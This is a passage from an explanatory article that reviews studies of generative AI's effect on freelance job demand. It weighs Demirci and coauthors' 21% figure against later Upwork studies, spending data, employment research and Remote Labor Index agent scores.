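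Hannane, Demirci and Zhu (2024) gave similar advice in *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz reduziert Nachfrage nach Freelance-Arbeit auf Online-Plattformen*, published in DIW Berlin's weekly report. They called for targeted training and retraining in generative AI to prepare workers and soften the fall in demand for freelancers. Training can prepare workers, but it would raise demand only if trained freelancers offered something clients could not get from ChatGPT themselves.

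According to The Decoder, the three authors also advise companies to train low-wage workers in AI tools. But freelancers usually have no employer to pay for training. Fast Company Middle East quotes the group's advice to governments, which fits freelancers better and includes access to education, social safety nets and reemployment programs.

Zhu said in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has caused a massive drop in demand for online digital freelancers* that it remained to be seen whether organizations would be happy with the quality of AI's work. She wrote in her article for Imperial College London that new jobs emerge whenever technology displaces professions. Demirci's comments on AI concern work and business, and she has made no known public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

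### "Coming for almost all jobs"

In the Marketplace interview, Demirci said that generative AI is "coming for almost all jobs". Eight months of data from one freelancing platform can't establish this. Nearly all the jobs on the platform were remote, and the study's method depends on some jobs being largely unaffected by ChatGPT. Demirci also said, more cautiously, that generative AI could affect every sector. That is easier to defend, since a technology can change a job without eliminating it, but it is still a prediction.

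She supported the claim by comparing AI with factory robots. Researchers had found that a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption in manufacturing reduced employment in the industry by only about 3%. She acknowledged that the comparison was not one-to-one, but concluded from the size of the effects that generative AI is much more far-reaching.

The two figures can't support this conclusion because they measure different things. The robot figure counts people with jobs, while the freelancing figure counts new job posts, and hiring can drop sharply while employment barely changes. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, and each year 100 leave and 100 others replace them. If hiring falls by 21%, the industry still employs 979 people a year later, a fall of 2.1%.

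Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers over a similar period. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they, unlike Demirci, describe the effects they found as comparable in size to those of industrial robots. Their estimates are much smaller than Demirci's because they measured contracts and earnings.

### Other studies of freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou used data from Upwork, one of the largest online labor markets. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed work such as copyediting and proofreading got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less than if they had followed the trend in less exposed occupations. Freelancers in image work lost about as much after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The data cover only six to eight months after each release, but the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

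Within the same occupation, freelancers with the strongest records lost the most. The three suggest that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work nearly as good as that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay for a reputation.

Teutloff and colleagues followed more than 3 million posts on a global platform for about a year before and after ChatGPT's release. According to CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, demand fell by 50% for writing "About Us" pages and by 20–30% for translation. Demand rose by 24% for machine learning experts and nearly tripled for chatbot development.

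The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* adds that net demand for freelancers increased after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that ChatGPT is not the job killer many fear. But this finding comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT created more freelance work than it eliminated.

Teutloff and colleagues also treat coding as work that AI complements, whereas Demirci and her coauthors label it automation-prone. More recent data suggest that coding is too broad a category for either label. Chin, Kala and colleagues found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points.

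Chin and her coauthors work at OpenAI and Upwork, both of which have a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on freelancing. They found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Demand for writing evidently kept declining after Demirci's study. The comparison also implies that total posts fell, so the increase in net demand that Teutloff and colleagues found may not have lasted, at least on Upwork.

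Chin and colleagues also compared 63 types of work. In 43 of them, the pattern fits substitution, because work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork or work that they seldom do with it gained share. The other 20 went the opposite way, so they rejected a simple story of substitution.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from thousands of companies that are customers of Ramp, the expense-management company where he works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these companies' spending that went to online labor markets fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Most of the AI money must have come from budgets other than freelancing, since it far exceeds what the companies had ever spent on freelancers.

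Stevens then compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with those that had relied on them little. Among the heaviest users, each $1 drop in spending on freelancers came with a $0.03 rise in spending on AI. His separate estimates, a fall of 15 percentage points in the freelance share and a rise of 0.8 points in the AI share, imply a rise of about $0.05. Among the next-heaviest users, he found a rise of $0.30 for each $1 drop.

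The decline in freelance spending probably overstates AI's effect. Stevens included only companies that were already paying freelancers in early 2022. Some would have stopped anyway, for instance because a project ended, and the sample has no companies that started later to offset them. The heaviest users of freelancers also had the most spending to cut, and that spending was already declining before ChatGPT. Stevens cautions that his results don't imply a fall in total demand for labor.

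*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers the longest period. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts fell about 7.0% for freelancers in the most exposed work, such as translation, relative to those in unexposed work. In the last year of data, the difference was 9.6%.

This is good evidence that the effect did not fade after a few months. The estimate may even be too small, because the sample leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, and those who had stopped getting work may have been the most likely to leave.

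### Why the percentages differ

These studies give falls of 2%, 5%, 7% and 21%, along with an increase in net demand. They cover different platforms, periods and jobs, but the results would differ even if all of them had studied the same market. This invented example shows how:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job posts | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Contracts | 250 | 240 | −4% |
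| Average price per contract | $200 | $190 | −5% |
| Freelancers' total earnings | $50,000 | $45,600 | −9% |
| Clients' total spending on everything | $5,000,000 | $6,000,000 | +20% |
| Freelancers' share of that spending | 1.00% | 0.76% | −24% |

Here contracts fall much less than posts because employers fill 30% of posts instead of 25%. This could happen if many of the lost posts would have gone unfilled anyway, or if more bids per post make it easier to find someone suitable. Earnings fall more than contracts because prices also drop. The share of spending falls most, partly because the clients' other spending grew.

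A study that tracks individual freelancers can also show a smaller decline than one that tracks the whole market. If the market for writing shrinks by a tenth and a tenth of writers leave, the remaining writers can have as much work on average as before.

The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison. Siddiq and Zhang compare the most exposed work with work that has no exposure. For a freelancer with average exposure, their estimate implies a fall of only about 2%, close to what Hui, Reshef and Zhou found. For these reasons, Demirci's 21% is best read as a change in how often employers looked for help on one platform, not as the share of work or income that freelancers lost.

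### Whether adopting AI protects freelancers

Later evidence on Demirci's advice to adopt AI is mixed. In its favor, Chin and colleagues found that AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts for the same type of work in the same month. Hourly rates were higher too. But the AI-related projects also contained slightly more tasks, and the people who won them may have been better paid already, so the comparison doesn't show how much a given freelancer would gain by learning to use AI.

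Siddiq and Zhang's results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to stand out through skill. They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get, using four kinds of information: the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of the first three fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's release, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

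Some of the 7.8% follows automatically from the overall fall in contracts, because the four contributions must add up to that fall. But price became more important despite the fall, and contracts shifted toward cheaper freelancers. This suggests that clients increasingly see freelancers in exposed work as interchangeable. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Demirci's statement that the market is evolving to favor people who upskill, although the authors did not measure AI skills separately.

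Freelancers also face clients who use the same tools. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most participants used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that clients who know how fast AI makes the work expect to pay for less time. The client then gets much of the benefit from the freelancer's higher productivity.

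*From Producing to Validating* (2026) also warns that freelancers under pressure to keep up may rely on AI instead of learning skills in depth. This is more an argument than a measured result, but it makes Demirci's promise that adopters "will not be replaced" look too strong. Collins, the Kenyan essay writer, had adopted ChatGPT by 2023 and still lost a large part of his work.

### The dispute over ordinary employment

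Studies of freelancers can't show whether AI is reducing ordinary employment, and the direct evidence is disputed. Stanford economists analyzed payroll records from millions of American workers. According to Quartz's *Stanford warns AI is reshaping the job market*, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had dropped 13% since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. By contrast, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

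A 2026 review from Brookings concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. It contrasts the Stanford result with a study of US government household survey data, which found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. Other economists found a decline in job postings for exposed occupations, but it began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does.

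Researchers also have no agreed measure of exposure to AI. Some clerical occupations rank high when exposure is measured by what AI could do, but low when it is measured by how much workers use it. Exposed jobs may differ from others in other ways, such as how much companies over-hired during the pandemic. These problems affect freelancing research too. Ordinary employers may also respond to AI by changing what their staff do without changing how many they employ.

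Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found signs of this response. They used a language model to judge how many tasks AI could speed up in each of 9.4 million American job posts. This measure of exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, employers' shift away from more exposed jobs accounted for about 52% of the overall decline in exposure, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for about 39%. The result fits Demirci's remark to Marketplace that the content of jobs is changing as well as their number. But exposure stopped rising months before ChatGPT's release, so other causes probably played a part.

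### Advances in AI since the study

AI has improved a lot since July 2023, when the study's data end. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

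In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better conditions for the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Each agent in that test had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its work. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, so on small projects the AI might cost nearly as much as a freelancer.

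A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work, interaction with other people or a long wait for results, and some that are hard to evaluate, such as back-end software. The index also doesn't track demand closely. Demand for writing fell sharply in 2023, more than two years before any agent could complete more than a few percent of these projects. Many clients probably needed only a short text, which ChatGPT could already draft.

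Newer AI also makes Demirci's study harder to repeat. The Remote Labor Index includes audio and video work, two of the three parts of her comparison group, so these jobs may no longer be largely unaffected by AI. Demand for video freelancers has held up so far, with video and animation's share of Upwork posts rising 1.4 percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026. These figures and the contract data that end in March 2026 both predate Claude Fable 5.2.
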